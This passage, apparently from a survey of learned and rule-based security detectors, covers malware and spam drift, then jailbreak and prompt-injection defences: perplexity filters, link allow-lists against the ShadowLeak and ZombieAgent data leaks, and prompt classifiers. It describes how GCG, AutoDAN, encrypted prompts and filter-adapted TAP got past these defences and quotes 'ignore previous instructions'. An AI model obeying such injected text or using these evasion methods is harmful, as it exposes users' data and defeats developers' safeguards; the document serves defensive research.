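| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

A high share of malware can completely hide this decline. When 90% of the apps in both sets were malicious, Drebin scored 0.94 and MaMaDroid 0.96 on the time-ordered test, but a program that flags every app would score 0.95, with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1. With 10% malware, it would score only 0.18.

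Most of Drebin's errors were missed malware. Over the two test years it missed 3,851 malicious apps, more than half of the total, and flagged 965 harmless ones, or about 1.5%. Increasing the share of malware in its training data from 10% to 25% helped it catch about 1,000 more malicious apps, but it also flagged about 1,200 more harmless ones.

The test was still easier than real use in one respect. Pendlebury and colleagues labeled apps using VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus products on a file. They treated an app as harmless if no product flagged it and as malicious if at least four did. They left out the apps in between, about 13% of the collection they drew from, which a detector in real use would also have to judge.

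### What retraining recovers, and what it costs

To compare detectors over time, Pendlebury and colleagues calculated the F₁ score for each month and took the average. (They average each pair of neighbouring months first, so the first and last months count half as much as the others.) Drebin's average over the two years was 0.58. They then tested several ways of updating it every month. In the table, the last column assumes that a company can label 80 apps a day by hand, an estimate from earlier research:

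| Apps added to the training data each month | Labels needed over two years | Average F₁ | Days of labelling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0 |
| The 1% Drebin was least certain about | 709 | 0.71 | 9 |
| The least certain 5% | 3,589 | 0.78 | 45 |
| The least certain 25% | 17,989 | 0.82 | 225 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.82 | 900 |

About 30 well-chosen labels a month recovered more than half of what full retraining recovered. This method, called active learning, works because confirming a label the detector is already confident about usually changes the detector little. Labeling more than a quarter of the apps brought no further improvement.

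Another option was to set aside uncertain apps for a person to check instead of classifying them. This raised Drebin's average to 0.72, but left 10,283 apps to check, or almost 130 days of work at the same rate. For MaMaDroid, it lowered the average from 0.32 to 0.28.

Even with full monthly retraining, Drebin scored well below the 0.91 it reached on shuffled apps, and the experiment probably overstates what a company could achieve. Antivirus products sometimes change their verdicts, which take about a year to settle. The researchers chose old apps partly for this reason, which let them retrain on each month's apps with labels that nobody would have had at the time. A company that retrains every month has to use less reliable labels or pay people to examine the apps.

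Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, an extended version of the study, doubled the data to 259,230 apps and tested the detectors for four years. They compared Drebin with DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features:

| Monthly update | Drebin, first two years | DeepDrebin, first two years | Drebin, all four years | DeepDrebin, all four years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
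| None | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1% of apps labelled | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| All apps labelled | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Without updates, these averages imply scores of only about 0.38 for Drebin and 0.34 for DeepDrebin in the last two years. In the first study, a neural network kept its accuracy better than the other two detectors, possibly because it didn't depend as heavily on a few features. Kan and colleagues also describe DeepDrebin as more resilient, but it had no advantage over four years unless they updated it or adjusted the share of malware in its training data. A more complex model doesn't seem to remove the need for new labels.

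Labelling 1% of the apps required 1,993 labels over the four years, about 42 a month, and again recovered almost half as much as full retraining did.

### Other malware, and a problem with old mail

Android may change unusually fast. Kan and colleagues also tested a detector for Windows programs, trained on the first three months of 2017, and its score averaged 0.80 over the next 21 months. A detector for malicious PDF files, trained on four weeks of data from 2012, averaged 0.97 over the next ten weeks. Kan and colleagues attribute the difference from Android to Windows' slower development and the stable PDF format.

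The scores don't show how large this difference is. Kan and colleagues acknowledge that ten weeks may be too short for much to change. About 37% of the Windows programs were malicious, compared with 10% of the Android apps, so a high score was easier to achieve on Windows. The Windows detector did get worse at the start of 2018, but partly because the people who assembled the collection had deliberately included more elusive malware from that year.

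Old email presents a similar difficulty. *Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam* (Bhuthegowda, 2018) trained filters on spam from single years, such as 2000, 2005, 2010 and 2015, and tested each on other years. The spam came from an archive that Bruce Guenter had collected since 1998, using addresses that existed only to attract it. All the legitimate messages came from Enron, the energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. Large archives of legitimate mail are rare because people don't want to publish theirs.

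This breaks the second condition for a fair test. A filter that has to separate 2015 spam from Enron's mail can use any change in email between the two periods. For example, it might learn that a message mentioning smartphones is spam, because nobody at Enron had one. It could then do well on 2016 spam but block ordinary mail from the same year, and the test would not reveal this. The design is better suited to Bhuthegowda's other aim of tracing how the words that indicated spam changed.

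### Altering malware without breaking it

The Android experiments measure drift from every cause, including new Android versions and changes in what apps do. Drebin and MaMaDroid were research projects, so few malware writers had a reason to evade them in particular. A detector that protects millions of phones gives attackers more reason to adapt and might go out of date faster. Pendlebury and colleagues describe deliberate evasion as the worst case of concept drift but did not test it.

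Malware writers have less freedom than spammers because altered malware still has to work. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with attacks on image classifiers. An attacker can change the colour of any pixel and still have a valid picture, but changing one byte of a program can crash it, and replacing an instruction to write a file with one to read it changes what the program does. The attacker also can't make a series of tiny adjustments, because there is nothing halfway between reading and writing.

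How much protection this gives depends on what the detector measures. An attacker can add text to the end of a program file without affecting how the program runs, so a detector that counts words is easy to mislead. Adding requests to the operating system is harder, though Wagner and Soto showed it was possible. Rosenberg and colleagues note that many security classifiers combine several kinds of features, and an attacker may have to change all of them while keeping the program working.

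### Handwritten rules with learned weights

Web firewalls allow an unusually direct comparison of handwritten and learned detection, because a program can learn how much weight to give rules that people wrote. A web firewall inspects requests before they reach a website. In SQL injection, a common attack, an attacker enters database commands into a search box or other form, and a badly written website passes them to its database. ModSecurity, an open-source firewall, comes with rules for such attacks and, like SpamAssassin, adds up scores that people set by hand.

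*ModSec-AdvLearn* (2023) keeps the rules but learns their weights from examples of attacks and harmless requests. It then uses adversarial training. A program alters attacks until they get past the firewall, adds the successful ones to the training data, and the weights are fitted again. Here is a toy version with invented weights and a threshold of 5:

| Rule | Weight set by hand | Learned weight | Weight after adversarial training |
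| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: a word that is also a database command | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| B: an unmatched quotation mark | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| C: a comment symbol | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| D: a condition that is always true | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Suppose three requests arrive at a bookshop's website:

| Request | Rules matched | Weights set by hand | Learned weights | After adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
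| A customer searches for "select O'Brien novels" | A, B | 6, blocked | 2, passed | 2, passed |
| Known attack | A, B, C, D | 12, blocked | 9, blocked | 7, blocked |
| Same attack without the comment symbol | A, B, D | 9, blocked | 4, passed | 6, blocked |

The weights set by hand block a customer, because whoever chose them didn't know what people type on this website. The learned weights avoid that error. But every attack in the training data contained a comment symbol, so most of the learned weight is on rule C, and an attacker who can leave the symbol out gets through. Adversarial training moves the weight to rule D, which this attack cannot avoid matching.

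Drebin has a similar weakness, because simple classifiers that add up weights tend to rely on a few features that worked well on the training data. *ModSec-AdvLearn* therefore tests models that restrict the weights, including a version of SecSVM, which spreads weight more evenly across features. Lowd and Meek's results had suggested the same remedy for spam. The paper also compares the weights before and after adversarial training to find which rules are hardest for attackers to avoid. Someone maintaining the rules by hand could use that information too.

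Earlier researchers had attacked ModSecurity automatically, some with fuzzing, in which a program makes many random changes and keeps those that help, and others with reinforcement learning or tree search. *ModSec-AdvLearn* claims to be the first to use adversarial training against such attacks and reports that it made the firewall more robust. Like Dalvi's filter, the method covers only the alterations its designers thought to generate. If a new form of SQL injection matches none of the rules, its total score is zero whatever the weights, and someone has to write a new rule.

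### The case for keeping rules

In 2010 Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson gave five reasons why machine learning was harder to use in network intrusion detection than in other fields. Errors have serious consequences, because an analyst has to investigate every false alarm and a single missed attack can do great damage. A detector that only flags unusual traffic leaves the analyst to work out what is wrong. Network traffic varies so much that it is hard to learn what is normal. Good training data are scarce, and detectors are hard to test soundly.

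Later systems have reduced the harm from errors mainly by limiting what a classifier can do on its own. Analysts at Facebook wrote rules that used classifiers' scores. One rule applied only to messages containing a link, and moved a message to the spam folder if one classifier gave a score above 0.41 for fake accounts and another gave a score above 0.74 for bad links. A classifier that was inaccurate overall could be very accurate within such limits. Facebook could also ask a suspicious user for further proof of identity instead of closing the account. To measure errors, it exempted a small group of users from each rule and observed what happened. For example, if people accepted most of the friend requests that a classifier had labeled unwanted, the classifier was probably wrong. A company that defends its own network against a few serious break-ins can't safely use this method, because it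 would have to let some of them through.

The type of model determines whether an alarm comes with an explanation. A firewall with learned weights can still list the rules that a request matched, and an analyst can check each one. Drebin can list the features that contributed most to its verdict. Pendlebury and colleagues found neural networks more accurate, but note that they are harder to interpret and take longer to train.

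The objections about varied inputs, training data and testing have held up better. Drebin's score fell from 0.91 to 0.58 when the researchers stopped mixing past and future apps, and recovering most of the loss required new labels every month. Handwritten rules go out of date too, but none of these experiments measured how fast a fixed set of rules would have declined on the same apps, so they can't show that learned detectors last longer. The advantage of learned detectors is that a few dozen labels a month can update thousands of weights without anyone analysing the new malware. But in the Android studies those labels came from antivirus products, many of which use signatures.

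## Keyword, link and perplexity rules for language models, since 2022

People attack language models in two main ways. In a jailbreak, a user writes a prompt that gets the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, such as explaining how to build a weapon. In a prompt injection, the model follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page, email or other document. Defenders have tried to stop both with fixed rules that look for forbidden phrases, block text that is too improbable, or restrict which links a model may open.

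### Why phrase lists do worse than in email

Keyword rules constrained spammers because recipients had to be able to read the advertisement. An attacker writing to a language model has much more freedom, because the model can follow a request in almost any wording and in many languages. Some models also understand encodings such as Base64, which turns text into a meaningless-looking string of letters and digits. *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) mentions known attacks that use Base64 and others that use ciphers.

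Suppose a filter blocks the phrase "ignore previous instructions". If each of the three words has ten substitutes, there are 1,000 wordings, and in 50 languages there might be 50,000. The blocklist would also need every sentence that makes the same request with a different structure. A filter can catch "l0ttery" by converting look-alike characters to letters, but no simple conversion reduces every paraphrase to one standard sentence. A program that could do this reliably would have to understand language about as well as the model it protects.

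A blocklist can still catch exact copies of known jailbreaks. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *AutoDAN* that people often post successful jailbreaks online, where companies can collect and block them, much as antivirus software uses signatures to block known viruses. This seemed promising while people had to invent each jailbreak by hand, which limited the supply. But the program in *AutoDAN* wrote varied jailbreaks automatically. Some set the request in a fictional city, some asked for an answer in Korean, and some presented the request as a programming problem.

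In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised against relying on phrase lists. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in their CV telling the recruiter's model to ignore its instructions and approve them for interview. David C warns readers to be wary of blocking known phrases, because there are "infinite ways to rephrase an attack". A list also blocks harmless documents. For example, a filter that blocks "ignore previous instructions" would stop a model from summarising his article, which quotes that phrase.

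David C also explains why the remedy for SQL injection doesn't work for prompt injection. A web developer can send a database its commands and the visitor's text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. A language model receives everything as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Developers can mark part of the sequence as data, which makes attacks harder, but nothing in the model enforces the mark. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as completely as developers can prevent SQL injection.

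### How a perplexity filter works

Some defenders tried a rule that doesn't depend on particular words. In 2023 Zou and colleagues published GCG, a program that searched for a string of about 20 tokens that, when added to a harmful request, would make a model comply. Attackers could find a string using white-box access to an open model and then use it on commercial models such as ChatGPT. GCG kept whatever changes made the model more likely to comply, whether or not the result was readable, so the strings looked like random fragments of words, code and punctuation.

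Language models estimate how probable each token is after the ones before it, so they can also measure how odd a text is. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of *t* tokens, where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token *i*,

perplexity = exp(−(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₜ) ÷ *t*).

Suppose a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/5 and 1/100. Their product is 1/1,000, and the perplexity is the cube root of 1,000, which is 10. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. A perplexity filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a set threshold.

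Because perplexity is an average, a long ordinary passage can hide a short odd one. Some filters therefore also calculate it for short stretches of the prompt, called windows, and block the prompt if any window is above the threshold. In this invented example, ordinary tokens have a probability of 1/10 each and the tokens of a random-looking string 1/10,000 each:

| Prompt | Tokens | Perplexity of the whole prompt | Highest ten-token window |
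| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary request | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Same request plus a random-looking string | 40 + 20 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Longer request plus the same string | 180 + 20 | 20 | 10,000 |
| Ordinary request plus a readable addition | 40 + 20 | 10 | 10 |
| A harmless line of code | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With a threshold of 50, the plain filter catches the string in the shorter prompt but not in the longer one. The windowed filter catches it in both. Neither filter catches the readable addition, and both block the harmless line of code.

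### What happened when the attack took the filter into account

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested both filters on five open models in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023). They set each threshold at the highest value in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so all of those requests passed. The filters only had to catch the strings that attackers added, while the model's training was supposed to handle the plain requests.

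Without a filter, unmodified GCG attacks succeeded 79% of the time against the model Vicuna and 96% against Guanaco. The plain filter let through at most 1% of the attack prompts on any model, and the windowed filter caught essentially all of them.

Jain and colleagues then gave the attacker white-box knowledge of the filter. They changed the search to favor low perplexity as well, and varied the weight given to this goal. At a weight of 10%, the attacks almost always passed the plain filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. That 20% overstates the attacker's success, because at this weight the attack worked only about as well as the harmful request alone. The search struggled to find strings that were both inconspicuous and effective.

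Shortening the attacker's strings from twenty tokens to ten raised their average success rate from 32% to 52%, and the rate at which they passed the windowed filter from 17% to 32%. Five-token strings did worse than ten-token strings on both measures.

The larger problem was false positives. On a set of ordinary instructions, the plain filter flagged 6% on average and the windowed filter 9%. With Guanaco, the windowed filter flagged 16%. Jain and colleagues round the average to one prompt in ten and call that rate untenable for a filter that rejects whatever it flags. They suggest using the filter to choose prompts for further treatment, such as having another model paraphrase them, which tends to destroy a carefully constructed string.

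They were also cautious about the filter's success against an informed attacker. Searching for text is slow because a token can't change by a small amount, and GCG already needed 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as much computation as similar attacks on image classifiers. A better search method might not have the same difficulty.

### A classifier with two features

Alon and Kamfonas had looked for a way to reduce the false positives. They used GPT-2, an older open model, to calculate the perplexity of 1,407 prompts generated with GCG and about 175,000 harmless ones. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts scored above 1,000. About 5% scored below 18, but these contained only the row of exclamation marks that the search starts from, so the researchers didn't count them as attacks. Some harmless prompts scored ten times as high as the attacks. These included single words and short phrases, especially if they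 contained code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English.

The harmless prompts with very high scores were mostly short, while the attacks were always fairly long because each contained a complete request and an added string. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a small classifier on two features, perplexity and length in tokens. It combines many simple decision trees. One tree might check whether the perplexity is above 300 and the prompt is longer than 30 tokens.

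They measured the results with the F₂ score, which resembles F₁ but gives more weight to missed attacks:

F₂ = 5 × caught ÷ (5 × caught + 4 × missed + false positives).

On the GCG attacks in the test data, the classifier scored 99.1%, compared with 91.6% for a perplexity threshold of 1,000 and 87.0% for a threshold of 400. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 attacks, and the published scores imply that it blocked about one of some 26,000 harmless test prompts. They also imply that the threshold of 1,000 blocked a few dozen harmless prompts and missed more attacks than the classifier, and that the threshold of 400 blocked roughly 250 harmless prompts.

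A learned detector therefore fixed the false positives, at least on this data, mostly by using length as a second feature. Alon and Kamfonas say the separation is visible when they plot perplexity against length, so an engineer could probably have drawn a useful boundary by hand. The harmless test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts. All the GCG attacks came from one program with its default settings, and nobody had tried to evade the classifier.

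Training did not help the classifier detect readable attacks. It missed all 23 hand-written jailbreaks in the test data, whose perplexity and length were similar to those of ordinary text. More training examples would hardly have helped, because neither feature contains any information about what a prompt asks for. Sethi and Kantardzic's worst case, in which attacks look harmless on every feature the detector measures, existed before any attacker had responded to the classifier.

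### Automated attacks that people can read

In the same year, Zhu and colleagues' program AutoDAN automated the writing of readable jailbreaks. If people had still had to write each one, companies might have kept up by blocking them as they appeared. AutoDAN writes from left to right, as a language model does, and chooses each token for both readability and effectiveness. GCG changes tokens anywhere in a string, which makes readable results difficult because changing an early word can spoil the sense of everything after it.

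Zhu and colleagues set a perplexity threshold of 884, which blocked 10% of more than 20,000 ordinary user prompts. They then attacked several open models, using harmful requests that the programs had not seen during the search. The results for Vicuna were:

| Attack | Perplexity of the added text | Success without the filter | Success with the filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCG | 287,884 | 96% | 0% |
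| GCG with a penalty for high perplexity | 1,143 | 87% | 21% |
| AutoDAN | 12 | 88% | 88% |

To push AutoDAN's success rate below 60%, the filter would have had to block more than 90% of normal prompts. The attack text was more predictable than most of those prompts, whose median perplexity was 126. The reported success rates are somewhat too high, because any answer that didn't begin with a standard refusal counted as a success. A manual check found that this overstated the rate on Vicuna by about 10%. The overcount doesn't change the finding that the filter made no difference to AutoDAN.

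*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) describes low perplexity as a "de facto constraint that attacks must satisfy", partly because of perplexity filters. This adaptation by attackers is an example of adversarial drift. The filter still stops anyone who uses the original GCG and forces other attackers to use a better program. Once somebody has published such a program, though, the next attacker needs little extra effort.

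### Perplexity rules in 2025 and 2026

Later tests found the same division between readable and unreadable attacks. One was *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which tested a perplexity filter among several defences for Google's models. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) tested perplexity filters against 1,012 prompts from five attack methods, including GCG and AutoDAN. They deliberately chose 1,012 harmless prompts with a perplexity range similar to that of the more readable attacks, so a threshold on the whole prompt was bound to do little better than guessing. The windowed filter was the more interesting test.

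The best windowed filter had an F₁ score of 0.74 on LLaMA-2-7B. This is only slightly better than blocking every prompt, which would have scored 0.67 because half of the prompts were attacks.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues propose measuring something else. Before each token, a model can be more or less uncertain about what comes next, whichever token then follows. This uncertainty is called entropy. They found that it tends to rise and stay high in text that a program has optimised as an attack, even if the text is fluent. Their filter works in four steps:

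1. Measure the model's entropy at each token of the system prompt, the fixed instructions that the developer puts before every conversation. Record the median and the typical spread.
2. At each token of the user's prompt, calculate how far the entropy is above or below that median, in units of the spread.
3. Add these values to a running total, and reset the total to zero whenever it would become negative.
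4. Raise an alarm if the total reaches a threshold.

For example, if the values are +1, −1, +1, −1, the total never exceeds 1. If five values of +1 follow, it reaches 5. A single surprising word has little effect, but a long run of moderately high values sets off the alarm.

This filter had an F₁ score of 0.82 on LLaMA-2-7B and beat the best windowed filter on all six models tested. It also needs no training beyond choosing a threshold. But the improvement comes from a new feature that the five attack methods had no reason to control, because they all predate the filter. Perplexity had the same advantage against GCG in 2023. The entropy filter is also designed to detect optimised text added to a request, so these results give little reason to expect it to catch a jailbreak that a person writes from scratch.

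The perplexity rule does worse still when a language model writes the attack. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) attacked systems that retrieve documents and give them to a model with the user's question. The attacker had black-box access to the system and could plant one document for each question. The document suggested that sources disagreed or that the matter was uncertain, and the model then gave a fluent answer that told the user almost nothing. The document didn't need to contain a false answer or an obvious command. In the main experiments, the attack succeeded on at least 79% of questions on average for every combination of model and question set.

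Zhang and colleagues then compared the perplexity of the planted documents with the perplexity of harmless documents the system had retrieved. They reported the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen planted document has a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect filter would score 1, and guessing would score 0.5.

| Questions | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Questions that require combining several facts | 0.760 |
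| General factual questions | 0.548 |
| Financial questions | 0.197 |

On general questions, blocking documents with high perplexity worked about as well as guessing. On financial questions it did worse than guessing. The planted document was the more predictable one in about 80% of comparisons, probably because a language model wrote the planted documents and people wrote the others. A defender could instead block documents that are too predictable, but this would usually be wrong for questions that combine several facts, where the planted documents tended to have higher perplexity. Even on those questions, Zhang and colleagues found that any practical threshold for high perplexity would cause many false positives.

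### Rules about links

A defender can also leave the text unfiltered and restrict what the model does after reading it. OpenAI has done this with the links ChatGPT opens. In June 2025 the security company Radware reported an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which gathers information from the web and from a user's accounts. Hidden instructions could make the agent add private information to the end of a web address and then open it, without the user clicking on anything. Websites routinely record the addresses visitors request, so whoever controlled the site could read the information. According to CIO Influence (2025), OpenAI told Radware on 3 September that it had fixed the problem, and Radware (2025) announced the attack two weeks later under the name ShadowLeak.

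Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reports that OpenAI's first rule let ChatGPT open an address only exactly as it had received it, and made it refuse to add anything even if told to. The same researcher then found an attack, called ZombieAgent, that got around this rule. The attacker prepared complete links in advance, and the agent leaked private information one character at a time by opening them unchanged, which the rule allowed. The rule's designers had assumed that information could leave only as an addition to an address, but an agent's choice of which addresses to open also conveys information.

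OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) describes a stricter rule about which links ChatGPT may open. OpenAI keeps an index of public web addresses, compiled by a program with no access to users' conversations or accounts. The agent can open a link automatically if its exact address is in the index. Otherwise, the agent has to look for another source, or the user sees a warning and decides whether to open the link. An address that was already public before the conversation is much less likely to contain something private from it.

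This rule is an allow-list of individual addresses. OpenAI considered a simpler list of trusted sites but found two problems. Many reputable sites forward visitors to other addresses, so a link can begin at a trusted site and end at the attacker's. A short list would also produce frequent warnings, and people who see too many warnings learn to click through them. The new rule still has false positives. For example, if a colleague emails a link to a private document, the address probably won't be in a public index, so the user will have to approve it.

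### Recognising attacks and limiting their effects

Phrase lists and perplexity filters are meant to recognise attacks, and an attacker can evade them by rewriting the text. A rule about links applies however persuasive or well disguised the text is. David C recommends putting more effort into such limits, which ordinary software can enforce without relying on a language model's judgement. He quotes the principle that when a model processes material from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. A model that reads email from strangers should therefore have no access to tools that a stranger couldn't use.

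OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) makes a similar case based on attacks the company has seen. The most effective attacks increasingly resemble the tricks that fraudsters play on employees. One example from 2025 looked like a routine message about a company restructuring and worked in half of the tests. OpenAI says that filters that classify inputs as malicious or ordinary usually miss such messages, because catching them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. It compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. The employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so it limits how much the worker can refund.

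The ZombieAgent case shows that a limit can also fail if it forbids one method of causing harm and leaves another open. But that failure was easier to repair than a gap in a phrase list, because OpenAI could consider what a link might reveal and write a rule for any link, without predicting the wording of the next attack. OpenAI claims only that the rule is meant to stop an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through a URL. A page that passes can still contain false information or harmful instructions.

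Limits work only where the harm depends on an action that a program can control. In a jailbreak, the harm is usually in the answer, which goes to the person who asked for it. Zhang and colleagues' planted documents also caused harm through the answer, without any link or tool. In such cases a defender still has to judge what the text means, which neither a list of phrases nor a perplexity score can do.

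## Trained prompt classifiers since 2023: what they stop and where they fail

Another language model can judge what a prompt means, so since 2023 companies have trained small ones to read each prompt before the main model does and block those that look like attacks. These prompt classifiers stop most published jailbreaks. But researchers who could adjust their attacks to a particular classifier have usually got past it, often within a few dozen attempts.

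### How a prompt classifier is built

Developers start with a language model that has already learned from a large amount of ordinary text. They then adapt it in four steps:

1. Collect harmless prompts and known attacks, and label them. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, trained classifiers of this type on 20,000 examples for each task.
2. Replace the part of the model that predicts the next token with one that returns a single score *z*. The estimated probability of an attack is then *p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*)).
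3. Adjust the model's weights to reduce its total penalty on the examples. The penalty is −log *p* for an attack and −log(1 − *p*) for a harmless prompt. If *p* is 0.9, that is about 0.1 for an attack but 2.3 for a harmless prompt.
4. Choose the threshold above which the classifier blocks a prompt.

The last step depends on how many false positives the company will accept. Here is an invented test on 10,000 harmless prompts and 1,000 attacks:

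| Threshold for *p* | Harmless prompts blocked | Attacks caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 200 (2%) | 970 (97%) |
| 0.9 | 50 (0.5%) | 920 (92%) |
| 0.99 | 10 (0.1%) | 850 (85%) |

A company that is willing to refuse one harmless prompt in 1,000 would choose 0.99 and miss 15% of the attacks.

A prompt classifier can catch paraphrases because of what its underlying language model learned before it was trained as a classifier. "Ignore previous instructions" and "disregard what you were told earlier" have no words in common, but "ignore" and "disregard" appear in similar contexts in the model's training text, so the model represents the two sentences by similar numbers. A classifier trained on the first will tend to give the second a high score too. The same can work for translations. However, most prompt classifiers are much smaller than the models they guard, so an attacker can look for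 wordings that the classifier misses but the larger model still follows.

### What happened to detectors for altered images

Researchers had earlier tried something similar with images. Small changes to an image's pixels can make a classifier misread it even when people see no difference, so some researchers trained a second model to detect altered images. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten detection methods. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined defences that hid the gradients, which an attacker uses to work out how each small change affects the result. They found that hiding the gradients gave a false sense of security.

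An attacker with white-box access can target the classifier and its detector together by looking for a change that misleads the classifier and keeps the detector's score low. Jain and colleagues did the same to perplexity filters by making their search favour low perplexity.

Nasr and colleagues argue that researchers forgot this lesson when they turned to language models. Most tested their defences on old jailbreaks, or with general attack programs they hadn't adapted to the defence. Attacks on text are also harder to automate. Simple programs found better attacks on images than people did, but skilled people still did better than programs against language models, so a defence that withstands every standard program can still be weak against a skilled person.

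### Two studies with opposite results

Two recent studies give seemingly conflicting results on whether prompt classifiers work. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six filters against ten published jailbreak methods, using 417 harmful requests and seven language models from 2023 and 2024. Nearly every method could be detected by at least one filter. Nasr and colleagues attacked four prompt detectors and got past three of them more than 90% of the time.

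Xin and colleagues' result needs a qualification, because one of their filters, the 2024 version of Meta's PromptGuard, blocked everything. They also tested the filters on harmful requests without any jailbreak and on harmless prompts about the same topics:

| Filter | Harmful requests caught | Harmless prompts blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LlamaGuard (Meta) | 96% | 6% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% |
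| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 99% | 14% |
| PromptGuard (Meta) | 100% | 100% |

The claim still holds without PromptGuard. As a filter, o3, a general-purpose reasoning model prompted to judge each text, let through at most 9% of the prompts from any method on any target. But in a timing test it took about seven seconds and cost about one cent per conversation, or nearly $10,000 for a million. The 14% of harmless prompts it blocked probably overstates how often it would block ordinary traffic, because those prompts were deliberately close to harmful ones, such as a request for a history of bomb technology.

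Weaker filters often miss requests encrypted with the jailbreak method CodeChameleon, which includes a decryption program in the prompt. OpenAI's moderation service flagged at most 10% of these prompts, LlamaGuard between 35% and 56%, and o3 at least 97%. A filter can't assess a request that it can't decrypt, even if the model it protects can. LlamaGuard did better on the models' answers, most of which were not encrypted.

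Nasr and colleagues studied prompt injection against a simulated office assistant that could read messages and send email. Their attack program used a language model to write hidden instructions, tried them on the defended system, and revised them up to 800 times. After each attempt, the program received the assistant's output and the detector's verdict and confidence score. The table gives results for two of the models they tested as the assistant. The last column shows how many ordinary tasks the assistant completed, a number that falls when a detector blocks harmless material.

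| Detector | Attack success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median attempts needed | Attack success, GPT-5 Mini | Median attempts needed | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 13 | 75% | 58 | 74% |
| PromptGuard, version 2 | 94% | 21 | 75% | 45 | 72% |
| Protect AI | 90% | 30 | 81% | 81 | 39% |
| Model Armor (Google) | 90% | 22 | 56% | 76 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 46 | 49% | 82 | 39% |

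The medians include only successful attacks. For Protect AI, the researchers also left out some tasks that the detector accidentally made impossible, so its success rates aren't directly comparable with the others.

Most of the jailbreak methods in the first study were written to defeat a model's own training, without regard to any filter. The attacker in the second study knew a detector was there, could measure how close each attempt came to passing, and had far more attempts. The kinds of attack also differed, since a jailbreak has to ask for something harmful, while a hidden instruction might only ask the assistant to send an email or delete a file. Whether such a request is an attack depends on who wrote it, so a detector that sees only the text can't block it without also blocking many ordinary messages.

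Xin and colleagues ran a small test that isolates the effect of feedback. They used TAP, a program in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a jailbreak for another, against a model guarded by OpenAI's moderation service. Standard TAP stops once the guarded model gives a harmful answer, even if the filter would block it. The adapted version continues until an answer also passes the filter.

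| Version of TAP | Success against the defended system | Average rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 28.4% | 2.0 |
| Adapted to the filter | 88.3% | 3.4 |

With no filter, the attack succeeded 97.6% of the time. The same attack on the same filter looks mostly blocked or mostly successful depending on whether the program checks the filter's decision. Xin and colleagues conclude that filters make jailbreaks meaningfully harder, but here the filter added fewer than two rounds of rewriting.

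Nasr and colleagues say they did not aim to study how hard each defence is to break. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, as cryptographers do. Their counts of attempts still give some idea of how much effort an attack takes. In attacks on Gemini, PIGuard raised the median number of attempts from 13 to 46, which is still very few for a program. By comparison, Lowd and Meek's spammer typically needed at least 9,000 test messages.

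Hiding a detector's confidence score, as a commercial product might, doesn't protect it when many people are trying to beat it. Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, in which people saw only what the assistant did and whether their attack had worked. Of the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that the competition shared with the attack program, the program succeeded on 69%. At least one participant succeeded on every combination, although the best individual who tried them all succeeded on 75%. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

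### Anthropic's classifiers and the people paid to beat them

Anthropic has published the most detailed record of a prompt classifier under sustained attack. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the company's effort to stop people from using its Claude models to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The work focused on universal jailbreaks, methods that get detailed answers to nearly every question in a field. Somebody without expertise needs help with many steps in a row, so a method that works only occasionally helps them much less. If each of ten steps has an independent 60% chance of a detailed answer, the chance of getting all ten is about 0.6%.

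Real examples of such requests are scarce, so the researchers generated their training data from written rules:

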